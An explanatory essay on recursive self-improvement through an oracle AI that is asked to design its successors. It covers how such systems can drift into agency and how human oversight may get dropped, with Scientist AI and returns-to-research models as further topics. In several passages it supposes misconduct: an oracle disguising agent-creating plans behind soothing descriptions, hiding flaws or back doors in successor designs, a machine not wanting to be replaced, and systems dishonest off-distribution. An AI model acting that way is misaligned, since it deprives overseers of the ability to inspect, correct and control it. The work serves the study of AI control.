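# Recursive self-improvement through people: asking a question-answering AI to design its successor

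## Oracles, successors and the design cycle

Someone who controls a question-answering AI can ask it how to build a better one. If the answer is good, that person can have the better system built, ask it the same question, and repeat the process. The AI only produces answers, and people do the rest. This is one form of recursive self-improvement, in which people or programs use an AI's abilities to produce a more able AI, then use that AI in the same way. Writers on AI have discussed it on and off since about 1960. It gets less attention than the version in which a program rewrites its own code, and it has its own problems because people carry out the steps between one system and the next.

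An oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to questions. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on how to control such systems, defines it almost identically, as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". (The word has a different meaning in computability theory, where an oracle is a black box that settles a mathematical question in a single step.) The definition covers only the system's output and leaves open how it works inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought people drew too much comfort from it. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide, he argued that an oracle still has to steer its own thinking and pick one useful answer out of a vast number of useless ones, and that it needs goals of some kind to do so.

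The holder is the person or organisation that controls an oracle and decides what to ask it and what to build. An agent is an AI that takes actions in pursuit of a goal without a person carrying out each step. A successor is an AI built from a design that an earlier AI supplied, in whole or in part. It may be another oracle or an agent, depending on what the holder asked for and what the design turned out to contain. A design cycle is one round of asking for a design, receiving it, building it, testing it and adopting the result.

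### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and he expected an "explosion" at that point. Good (1962) set out the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. If people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he reasoned, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He called such machines "oracles", wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

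The date was badly wrong, but Good's procedure is nearly the same as the design cycle. People teach the machine and ask it for a design, and the machine supplies one. Good did not say who would build the new machine or check that it was better.

His best-known statement of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later writers usually date it to 1965), is shorter and has less in it about people. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, his name for runaway growth in machine ability, though others have since defined the phrase in several ways. The definition guarantees that the first machine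 is a better designer than its makers, but an explosion also depends on how much better the next machine is and how long it takes to arrive, which the definition leaves open. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This version of the argument therefore still relies on a machine that answers a question for people.

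Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the vocabulary that most later writers use. Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into four types, which he called castes:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of aims that may be very long-range.
- A tool is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals at all.

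Genies and sovereigns are both agents in the sense given above. The boundaries between oracles, genies and sovereigns are not firm. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as genies designed only to answer questions.

Bostrom's more important point was that the choice of type does not limit what a holder can finally get. As *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, each type can more or less stand in for the others, so they do not differ in ultimate capability. An oracle, asked for the easiest way to get some command carried out, can reply with step-by-step instructions, or with the source code for a genie. A genie that receives no commands except to answer questions serves as an oracle. A sovereign whose only goal is to do what its owners would have commanded behaves much like a genie. (The argument runs through those three. About tools Bostrom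 had a separate complaint, that software able to search powerfully enough for solutions might come to behave like an agent without anyone having planned it.)

People can control an oracle in a way they cannot control a sovereign, by sealing it off from everything except its question channel. Bostrom argued that anyone thinking of confining a genie that has physical equipment might do better to take the equipment away and ask for blueprints. That is sensible advice, but a blueprint could be for a better AI, and it would leave the sealed room through the channel that people deliberately keep open.

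In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". An agent works out the best action and performs it, while a tool works it out but only shows it to a person, who may ignore it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could but only displayed them. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate working out an action from performing it, and could then leave the performing to people.

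Karnofsky had already sketched such a system as a few lines of code in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the Singularity Institute's worries more seriously. The program in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) goes through every possible action, predicts its outcome, scores that outcome against what the user wants, and on its last line reports the highest-scoring action. This makes it an oracle by the definition above. Karnofsky said that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the reach of the people and computers of the day. That function worried Tallinn, who went on to ask whether an obvious way to make the program more powerful was to ask it how to improve its own source code. Karnofsky answered "Maybe".

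### One round of the cycle

A design cycle has five steps.

| Step | What goes in | Who does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The holder's aims, and what the holder knows about the present oracle | The holder | A question, with some idea of what would count as a good answer |
| Answer | The question, background material, computing time | The oracle | A design, perhaps with reasons and a forecast of how well it will work |
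| Build | The design, money, chips, electricity, data | Engineers and the machines they run | A working system that nobody has yet relied on |
| Test | The new system, the old one for comparison, a set of tasks | Engineers and reviewers | Measurements, and a judgement that the system is better, worse, unsafe or unclear |
| Adopt | The judgement | The holder | A successor in the oracle's place, or a new question to the old oracle |

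The oracle works in one of the five rows. The human steps are the parts of the other four rows that wait for a person: choosing the question, reading the answer, building, reviewing and approving.

An oracle with no information about its own construction has little to work from when asked to design its successor, which is why Good had people teach the machine how it was made before they asked it for anything. The holder also has to want a better oracle more than the other things the present one could provide. Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about whether a holder would. Tallinn thought that for a developer with no concern for safety, better source code would be by far the easiest gain. Karnofsky thought the owner would seek weapons or medical advances as soon as possible, and would first find out whether the machine could deliver those without modification. If he is right, a holder could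 have a very powerful oracle for some time before the first design cycle began, or might never begin one.

The oracle's answer is a proposal that somebody still has to turn into a system. This means gathering the materials and, with present-day AI, training the network, a long computation that adjusts its numerical settings to fit a large body of data. An oracle that thinks faster does not shorten this process unless it proposes a design that trains faster.

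Karnofsky saw a difficulty in testing the successor. He could imagine an oracle clever enough to cure every disease that still could not find changes to its own method of prediction and establish that they were improvements in every domain. The human method, he pointed out, came from millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and the oracle would have no such history to draw on. His view was roughly that whether greater intelligence could make up for this depended on how much greater it was. If this worry is sound, the holder cannot rely on the oracle to predict whether the successor will be better, and can find out only by building it and trying it. Engineers can learn something by measuring performance on particular tasks, but a system can do well on the tasks they thought to include and badly on others.

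The process becomes recursive when the holder builds a better oracle and asks it the next design question. A holder who uses the new oracle only for drug discovery has completed one design cycle and stopped.

### What a design answer contains

"A design for a better AI" could arrive in several forms, and real answers would probably mix them.

- An architecture is the plan of the network: which computations it performs, how they connect, how large each part is.
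- A training recipe sets out how to get from an untrained network to a useful one. It covers the order of the stages, what the training rewards, how fast the settings change and when to stop.
- Training data is the material the successor learns from. An oracle can write this itself, in the form of worked solutions, for example, or verdicts on other systems' answers.
- Code is a program that engineers can run as it stands, perhaps to speed up one calculation within training. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, gives its answers in this form.
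- A chip layout is the arrangement of circuits on the hardware that will train or run the successor.

The parts of a successor's design make very different demands on the people who receive them. A new architecture may fit on a page, which a specialist can read and assess. Training data may run to more text than any team could read, so people sample it and hope the rest is similar. The data also doesn't describe the successor, so whatever the successor picks up from it was never written down as a feature. Engineers can test new code the same afternoon, but a chip layout has to be manufactured first, and a mistake in it is expensive.

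Any of the five can be a partial plan. If an oracle contributes one better training method to a system that engineers otherwise designed themselves, the result is already a successor. This makes the idea less exotic than a machine handing over full blueprints for its replacement, but it also makes it harder to say when the first design cycle takes place.

### Self-rewriting programs and ordinary engineering

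People easily confuse the design cycle with a program that rewrites itself without human involvement. Good moved from one to the other within a couple of sentences. He remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. That may deal with the selfishness, but it also removes the point when someone compares the old machine with the new one and decides whether to switch.

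Tallinn distinguished three cases for an oracle. It may be unable to predict the effects of changes to its own code, in which case he saw no takeoff. It may be able to predict them and make the changes itself, which is the classic self-rewriting program. Or it may be able to find improvements but not make them. The design cycle starts from this third case and adds a person who makes the improvements for the oracle. Tallinn thought the third case unstable because somebody could connect a trivial "master" program that queries the oracle for code improvements and implements them, which is the person's role in the design cycle.

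The two arrangements differ greatly in practice, though their code may differ very little, because a person in that position can misread the answer, run out of money, take a month over it, or refuse. Karnofsky also thought the arrangement with people in it was more likely. He expected developers to build tools and work with them on the way to general AI, and could not see how a machine less intelligent than a human would get there just by editing its own source code. He said trial and error inside a simulation could work for chess, but general intelligence would seem to require simulating the whole world.

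Ordinary engineering with software tools differs from a design cycle. Tallinn compared the use of early AIs in their own development to compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions a machine can run. Programmers routinely use a compiler to compile its own next version, but the compiler adds no ideas to that version. Any improvement comes from a person writing better source code, and the new compiler is no more able than the old one to invent a successor. In a design cycle, the AI supplies some of the ideas, and the system people build from them is better at supplying ideas for the next round.

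Still, it is not always clear whether a system counts as an AI's successor. An AI that completes a programmer's half-typed line of code has, strictly speaking, supplied part of a design, but calling the result its successor for that reason alone stretches the word. The term fits better the more the AI contributes ideas its engineers would not have come up with.

The design cycle is distinctive because it has people in it, and two questions about them matter most. One is how much they slow it down. Bostrom thought the speed and convenience gained by removing the human intermediary were hardly worth the loss in safety. *Superintelligence 15* gives reasons to think that keeping people involved could be a greater disadvantage than this suggests. Checking in with an AI once a day causes little delay if it does an enormous amount of work in between, but requiring a person to understand every decision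 about how it used its internal resources would make it very slow. AIs under that sort of oversight might lose out to more autonomous ones. Tallinn expected competing groups to respond to this pressure by cutting the time their machines spent waiting for the next human interaction.

The other question is how well people check what they build. Bostrom's case for blueprints assumes that somebody can inspect them. The reading group's guide raises a doubt about a related safeguard, a genie that describes the results of a command before carrying it out. The guide argues that if the genie has unknowingly misunderstood what people value, it can't point out the detail that would have made them refuse. An oracle could likewise fail to point out a flaw in its design for a successor. Its holder is poorly placed to find the flaw, having asked for the design because nobody on the staff could produce one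 as good.

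## How a cycle of questions and answers can produce an agent

An oracle takes no actions, but the successor it helps design could be an agent, which does. This can happen in three ways. The holder can ask for an agent directly. The holder can ask for the best plan to reach some goal, and that plan may be to let the AI act. Or the holder can repeatedly ask only for a more accurate oracle and gradually end up with an agent. The third way sounds the most harmless and is probably the hardest to prevent.

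### Asking for an agent

The simplest case involves no trick and no malfunction. The holder asks for the design of an AI that acts, and builds it.

The holder may not need a new design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could make an agent out of an oracle. A program asks the oracle what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and asks again, with the result added to the question. Although the oracle still only answers questions, it and the program together are an agent. The program is close to the "master" program that Tallinn imagined, except that it acts on the world and doesn't change the oracle's code.

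Holders have commercial reasons to do this, which the essayist Gwern set out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He uses "tool" much as Karnofsky did, so an oracle is one kind of tool AI. He argues that customers mostly want results, and that advice is only a substitute. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination without driving. A person who has to approve each step also limits the speed of the whole process, as any slow step does under Amdahl's law. The better the AI gets, the more the holder gains by removing that person.

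Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By his account, from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided who won, some as trivial as a misclick. A chess team can tell when its human member has become a liability because games have a clear winner, but the holder of an oracle usually can't tell so easily and might remove the person too early.

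A cautious holder might ask for a safe agent. In his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that this would save no work, because an oracle able to answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must be as hard to build as the safe AI itself. To answer correctly, the oracle would already need to fully understand what "the right thing" means, which he considered the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful. One use they propose for a trustworthy question-answering system is helping researchers find out how to build a safe superintelligent agent, if it is possible. They would rather not ask an agent, because it might supply code with hidden back doors. So even people who want AI to stay non-agentic can foresee a holder asking for an agent one day.

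### Asking for the best plan

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that the holder of a question-answering AI may receive plans for an agent without wanting one. Suppose the holder asks for the best plan to reach a goal using only the resources they have, such as energy, money and influence. A good plan uses those resources as effectively as possible. The AI is one of them, and it is clever and perhaps able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The cleverer the AI, the better this plan becomes.

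The plan could make the AI an agent without stating this openly. It might be long and complicated, and have this result as a side effect. It might have engineers copy the AI's software into another system that acts. Or it might only have people consult the AI often and always follow its advice, in which case they carry out its actions for it.

Readers of the piece reasonably objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a finite task and stop will not create an agent that carries on, because that would disobey the "and stop". Google Maps does not answer a request for directions to one place with a route to another. The reply was that "and stop" ends only the tool's own calculation and does not limit what the plan does once somebody carries it out. That seems right, but the tool's holder can also put limits on the plan into the question. A crude limit, such as "no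 plan that uses AI", would exclude the obvious plans that create an agent, but also a great many useful plans.

In the same discussion, a defender of the argument granted that it was certainly true only in a toy setting, and that working out how far it extended to real systems would be a much longer project. Another participant suggested that the trouble starts when a tool can represent its own workings and predict the effect of changing them. Route-finding software can't do this, but an oracle in a design cycle can, at least in part, because the holder has to teach it how it works before it can design a successor. Armstrong's argument therefore applies better to the design cycle than to most of the software his critics had in mind.

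The oracle might disguise such a plan if it ranks its answers by what happens after people read them, since a soothing description can then win. If it ranks plans by how well they would work when followed, an alarming plan gains nothing from sounding harmless, and the holder can read it and refuse. But if the goal is a more accurate oracle, even an honestly described plan will sound reasonable. The present oracle may be the best researcher available, so the best plan may be to let it do the research.

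### Asking only for accuracy

Gwern's other argument, the one from intelligence, is that systems able to act also learn and predict better. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists choices that can improve a neural network, starting with those deep inside the calculation and moving outwards:

- which parts of an input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing
- which examples to train on, and how far to adjust the settings after each
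- which new data to request
- which network design to use
- which experiments to run in the outside world

Gwern argues that, at each level, a system that makes the choice itself can do better than one that takes whatever it is given. For example, a program learning to recognise animals from 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat does better if it can request more photographs of cats.

Choosing which questions to ask can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. For example, a learner might have to find an unknown threshold on a line where every point above it is a "yes" and every point below it is a "no". If it receives labels for random points, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the line. If it always asks about the midpoint of the remaining stretch, it needs only ten, because each answer halves the stretch. On toy problems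 like this one, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The savings are smaller in messier problems, though Gwern cites gains of 50% or more for well-chosen experiments over simple designs that divide the effort evenly.

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can, and sometimes more, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He concedes that the extra freedom makes systems harder to build and can make training much more expensive, and he expects the advantage to appear mainly in the long run. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, has argued that narrow tools will still win out economically.

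Gwern uses "action" broadly. A network acts, in his sense, when it gives more weight to some words in a question than to others, even if its only output is an answer. Much of his evidence concerns internal actions of this kind. His most striking case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began by predicting the moves of human players and went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues use the same program to support the opposite policy. They attribute its strength to the games it could generate from the known rules of Go, and conclude that a system with a good model of the world can produce its own training material without acting in the world. However, Go has only nine rules, which fit on a page of code, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for predicting which neural network will be more accurate.

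That is why the request for accuracy matters more than the other two. Machine-learning designs have to be tested to find out whether they work, and an oracle that can't run tests depends on people to run them and report the results. They may leave out failed runs or take a week to reply. In the line example this matters little, because someone only has to look up ten labels. Research on a new AI might involve thousands of small tests, each chosen based on the result of the one before. An engineer who spends all day copying the oracle's commands into a computer and the results back to the oracle will eventually suggest connecting the two.

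The cycle can produce an agent without anyone wanting one. People can contest a decision to ask for an agent, and a reader can reject a strange plan, but a series of small improvements to accuracy requires neither such a decision nor such a plan. One commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time, and the discussion produced no good answer.

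### Five generations of an invented oracle

Suppose a company asks its oracle in every design cycle how to make the next one more accurate. The company scores each successor on a private set of hard questions and adopts it if the score goes up.

| Generation | What is new | Why it raises accuracy | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers every question with one calculation of fixed length | Starting point | Choose the data, run every trial, build the successor |
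| 2 | Sets how long it computes on each question and searches a stored library | Hard questions need more work than easy ones | Choose the data, run every trial, build the successor |
| 3 | Picks its own training examples and lists the data it lacks | Examples it already gets right teach it little | Collect the missing data, run every trial, build the successor |
| 4 | Runs small training trials on a limited set of chips, choosing each after seeing the last | Design ideas that nobody has tried often fail | Set the limit, read a summary, build the successor |
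| 5 | Keeps notes between questions, runs trials continuously, and buys data and measurements from outside | Long projects no longer start from nothing each time | Approve the budget and the final design |

The system becomes an agent at generation 4, the first generation to pursue a goal through actions that no person carries out for it. Generation 3 chooses examples, but that choice changes only its own settings, and people fetch whatever else it requests. Generation 4 sends commands to machines, observes the results and picks the next command to raise a score. It is also no longer an oracle, because it outputs commands as well as answers. The company may not notice, because it still submits a question and receives a design.

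Bengio and colleagues use a somewhat different test, based on three "pillars" of agency that are each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (what a system can do to the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). Generation 4 has all three, though it can affect only what happens on its own chips. They add that pursuing a goal requires some lasting record of it. Generation 4 keeps such a record while it works on a single design question, and generation 5 keeps one indefinitely, so someone who reserves the word "agent" for systems with lasting aims could say that the system becomes one at generation 5. Dating the change to generation 4 is more useful to the company, because by generation 5 it has already given the system money and outside contacts.

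Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI trying to maximise the long-run accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. Generation 4 has little scope to do this, but Generation 5 could begin to, for example by commissioning measurements that disturb what it has to forecast.

The company and its oracle are imaginary, but products have gone the same way, as with Anthropic's move from chatbots to coding agents.

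### Separating the plan from the action

The obvious reply to all this is Karnofsky's view that programmers can separate working out an action from performing it. In a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, he specified that the tool calculates from an "existing data set". He added that it is a category error to speak of such a program as "wanting" anything, and that there is no reason to expect it to deceive.

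This reply works well against a plan to turn the AI into an agent, since the plan does nothing until somebody follows it. It works less well against the search for accuracy, because it assumes the AI works from an "existing data set". Google Maps can compare routes without driving any of them, but an oracle comparing designs for its successor soon runs out of existing data, and to get more, somebody has to train networks and see how they perform. In generation 4 the system displays its final answer and leaves people to build the successor, as Karnofsky recommended, but it has already taken actions while working out that answer.

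Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that an oracle needs goals just to search for good answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he named some of the subgoals: acquiring information, choosing efficient methods and improving the system's own code. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on a watch, the money that bought it and a brain that learned in infancy how to turn the head and look.

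He claimed that "have no effect on the world except through your answers" is very hard to state as a goal, not that nobody could build an oracle. Even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by tiny distances, and such effects can grow. A machine with an infinite penalty for any side effect would incur the penalty whatever it did, so the rule would give it no guidance.

This objection applies best to a machine that chooses its thoughts for their results, as Yudkowsky pictured in 2008. Engineers now find a network's settings largely through training, so much of the search happens before anyone asks the network a question. That search is still powerful, as he said, but searching for settings that fit a fixed body of data differs from searching for outputs that change the world. A safe oracle may depend on keeping the two separate.

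### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to keep a question-answering AI from becoming an agent is Scientist AI, proposed in a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which returns the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. Several restrictions serve this purpose. The training objective is fixed and does not depend on the system's interactions with the world. The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same reply. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw its output, which removes any advantage of making a self-fulfilling forecast.

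Scientist AI can still choose experiments. It favours those with a high expected information gain, H(T) − E[H(T | O)], which is the uncertainty (H) about the competing theories (T) before the experiment minus the average uncertainty left once the outcome (O) is known. People then perform or simulate the experiment, and the result becomes part of the data for the next round. This answers much of Gwern's case. The learner on the line needed ten labels instead of 1,000 because it chose its questions, and it would still have needed only ten if a person had looked up every answer.

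The newest result is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument about how such a system should come out of training and do not test a built one. Their central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours it for having good ones. They then bound the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with a filter on its answers:

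P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible predictors are sorted, before training, into groups with about the same training score. C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand (both invented numbers), the chance would be at most one in a million. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The inequality's usefulness depends on those two expectations, and the authors say that consequence-invariance is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

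The requirement also forbids choosing among versions of a predictor by the errors they made in use. A holder would violate it by running two candidate successors for a month and keeping the one with better results. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be included in a larger data set for a future training run, so the cycle can continue, but the holder has to compare candidates on fixed data.

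They also answer the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments and adapt as it goes. A separate program, with explicit rules that people can audit, can act while the predictor stays unchanged. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an agentic program might propose installing a software patch and a Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. This could well be safer than an ordinary agent, but it does not solve the problem for a holder who wants every successor to be an oracle, because the predictor and the program together take actions. The 2026 proof does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

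Rewarding correct answers would take fewer resources, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes. Developers can't observe a system's beliefs directly, so they reward true answers and hope for honesty. The resulting system may still be dishonest on questions unlike those in training, and how to design a successor that nobody has built is likely to be such a question.

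### What the holder would have to forbid

To keep every successor an oracle, the holder would need at least these prohibitions, and would have to apply them again in each generation:

- No program may carry out the oracle's answers automatically. The holder pays staff to do it and moves at their speed.
- The oracle may not start trials itself. It can name the next experiment, but a person runs it.
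- Nobody may train or select a successor on what happened after people used its answers. This gives up learning from real outcomes, including the most natural way of finding out which of two oracles is more useful.
- The oracle may not carry memory from one question to the next. Staff have to supply the background each time, and the oracle can't build on its own unfinished work.
- Nobody may build a design that breaks any of these rules, even if it would be more accurate.

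The line example illustrates how the ban on trials takes up more of the holder's time or computing power. A learner that can choose each trial after seeing the last finds the threshold in ten trials, but with a person in between, that means ten separate waits. Staff could save time by testing nine evenly spaced points at once, which narrows the stretch tenfold. Three such batches reach the same precision with only three waits, but they use 27 trials instead of ten. The loss grows as the research needs longer chains of trials.

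The burden of adopting Scientist AI itself is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor should not start from an existing language model, and the 2025 paper explains that models trained to imitate people may pick up human drives. A holder who followed this advice would set aside the most capable systems and start again with methods that Bengio and colleagues believed, in 2025, nobody had tried at that scale.

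## Whether each generation speeds up the next

A design cycle can keep producing better oracles and still slow down. Each new oracle is a better researcher than the one before, but its predecessors have already found the easiest improvements, so the remaining ones are harder to find. Whether the cycle speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. The holder's staff also add delays, but it is easier to start by imagining that they ask, build and test instantly.

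### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put both effects into one equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so when recalcitrance is high, a lot of effort buys a small gain. Bostrom gave no units for either quantity. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote out a simple version:

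dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

Here I is intelligence, aI is the effort the system contributes, b is the effort of outside researchers, and k is a fixed recalcitrance. Once the system contributes most of the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially, which Benthall took to be Bostrom's intelligence explosion. That is a rather mild explosion, because intelligence doubles at regular intervals. For the doublings to come closer together, recalcitrance would have to fall, or the system's effort would have to grow faster than its intelligence.

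Benthall objected that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, as a system uses up the discoveries that are easy to find. If it rises linearly, with cI + d replacing k, the rate of improvement levels off at a/c points a year. At ten points a year, going from 100 to 200 takes ten years, and going from 200 to 400 takes twenty.

He also argued that recalcitrance must become very high for prediction, which is central to intelligence. A system that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. It can't reason its way to better starting assumptions, because those are whatever it believes before it has learned anything. Data has no such limit, but the system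 has to get it from the outside world.

The objection about rising recalcitrance is good, but the argument about prediction is weaker. A ceiling constrains only a system near it, and AI has had a lot of room to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Benthall was also writing about a system that improves itself alone, whereas the holder of an oracle can give it new data and more chips. He accepted that his case was not decisive.

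An intelligence explosion requires that a gain in intelligence yield a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers stated in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). An oracle 10% more intelligent than its makers could then design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains would compound.

The premise could fail because of diminishing returns. If each gain is half the previous one, successive oracles improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Every successor is better than its predecessor, but even an endless series would never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Designing an AI also takes experiments, and an oracle that reasons twice as well doesn't get its experimental results twice as fast. Such gains are also hard to measure, because nobody has a unit in which one mind is 10% more intelligent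 than another. The premise doesn't specify how long each step takes, and neither does Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### The research-growth model

Economists who study research avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring efficiency. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for how research raises productivity, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software:

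growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. An oracle that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

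growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. The usual measure is the returns to research, r = λ/β, and the dividing line is r = 1.

In the simplest case, where λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research quadruples efficiency. The holder then has four times as much AI research labour, so the next doubling of the total takes less time. If r is 0.5, doubling the total makes the AI only 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

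The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year and λ is 1.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 24 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 48 | 17.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 4th | 96 | 20.2 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 192 | 24.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Total | 372 | 87.4 | 48.3 | 33.7 |

Efficiency keeps rising in every column, but five doublings take 31 years at r = 0.5 and less than three years at r = 2. If the r = 2 column continued forever, all the remaining doublings would happen within about the next seven months, and efficiency would become infinite. That can't happen, so the equation must stop being accurate before then, but we can't tell from the equation when.

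Values of r close to 1 are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 14.3 months at r = 0.8 and 10.7 months at r = 1.2, a difference that one lucky or unlucky discovery could easily hide. A holder could go several generations without knowing whether the cycle was speeding up. A lower λ makes it even harder to tell, because it reduces both speedups and slowdowns. With λ at 0.5 and r at 2, the second doubling takes 10.1 months instead of 8.5.

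The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research fully and immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead models a delay before an improvement raises research productivity, and allows for part of the potential gain to be lost.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from a period in which research effort R and efficiency A both grew at steady rates. If the growth rate of A is constant, then R^λ · A^(−β) must be constant too, which requires r to equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. AI needn't have done any of the research in that period, but the estimate assumes that research effort by AI will meet the same diminishing returns as human effort did.

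Erdil and colleagues used computer chess as one of their test cases. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has had frequent updates since 2013, and each version can be compared with earlier ones by how much computing it needs to play equally well. Research effort was much harder to measure. It could mean the few people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one, which gives a lower r for the same progress. Erdil and colleagues found that measures of research effort often failed to predict progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

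The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects earlier estimates, including four from 2025: one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The figures below are as Tadepalli reports them.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
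| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Growth of efficiency and research effort in particular domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates are also not fully independent, because several use similar data on computer vision or on the growth of AI companies.

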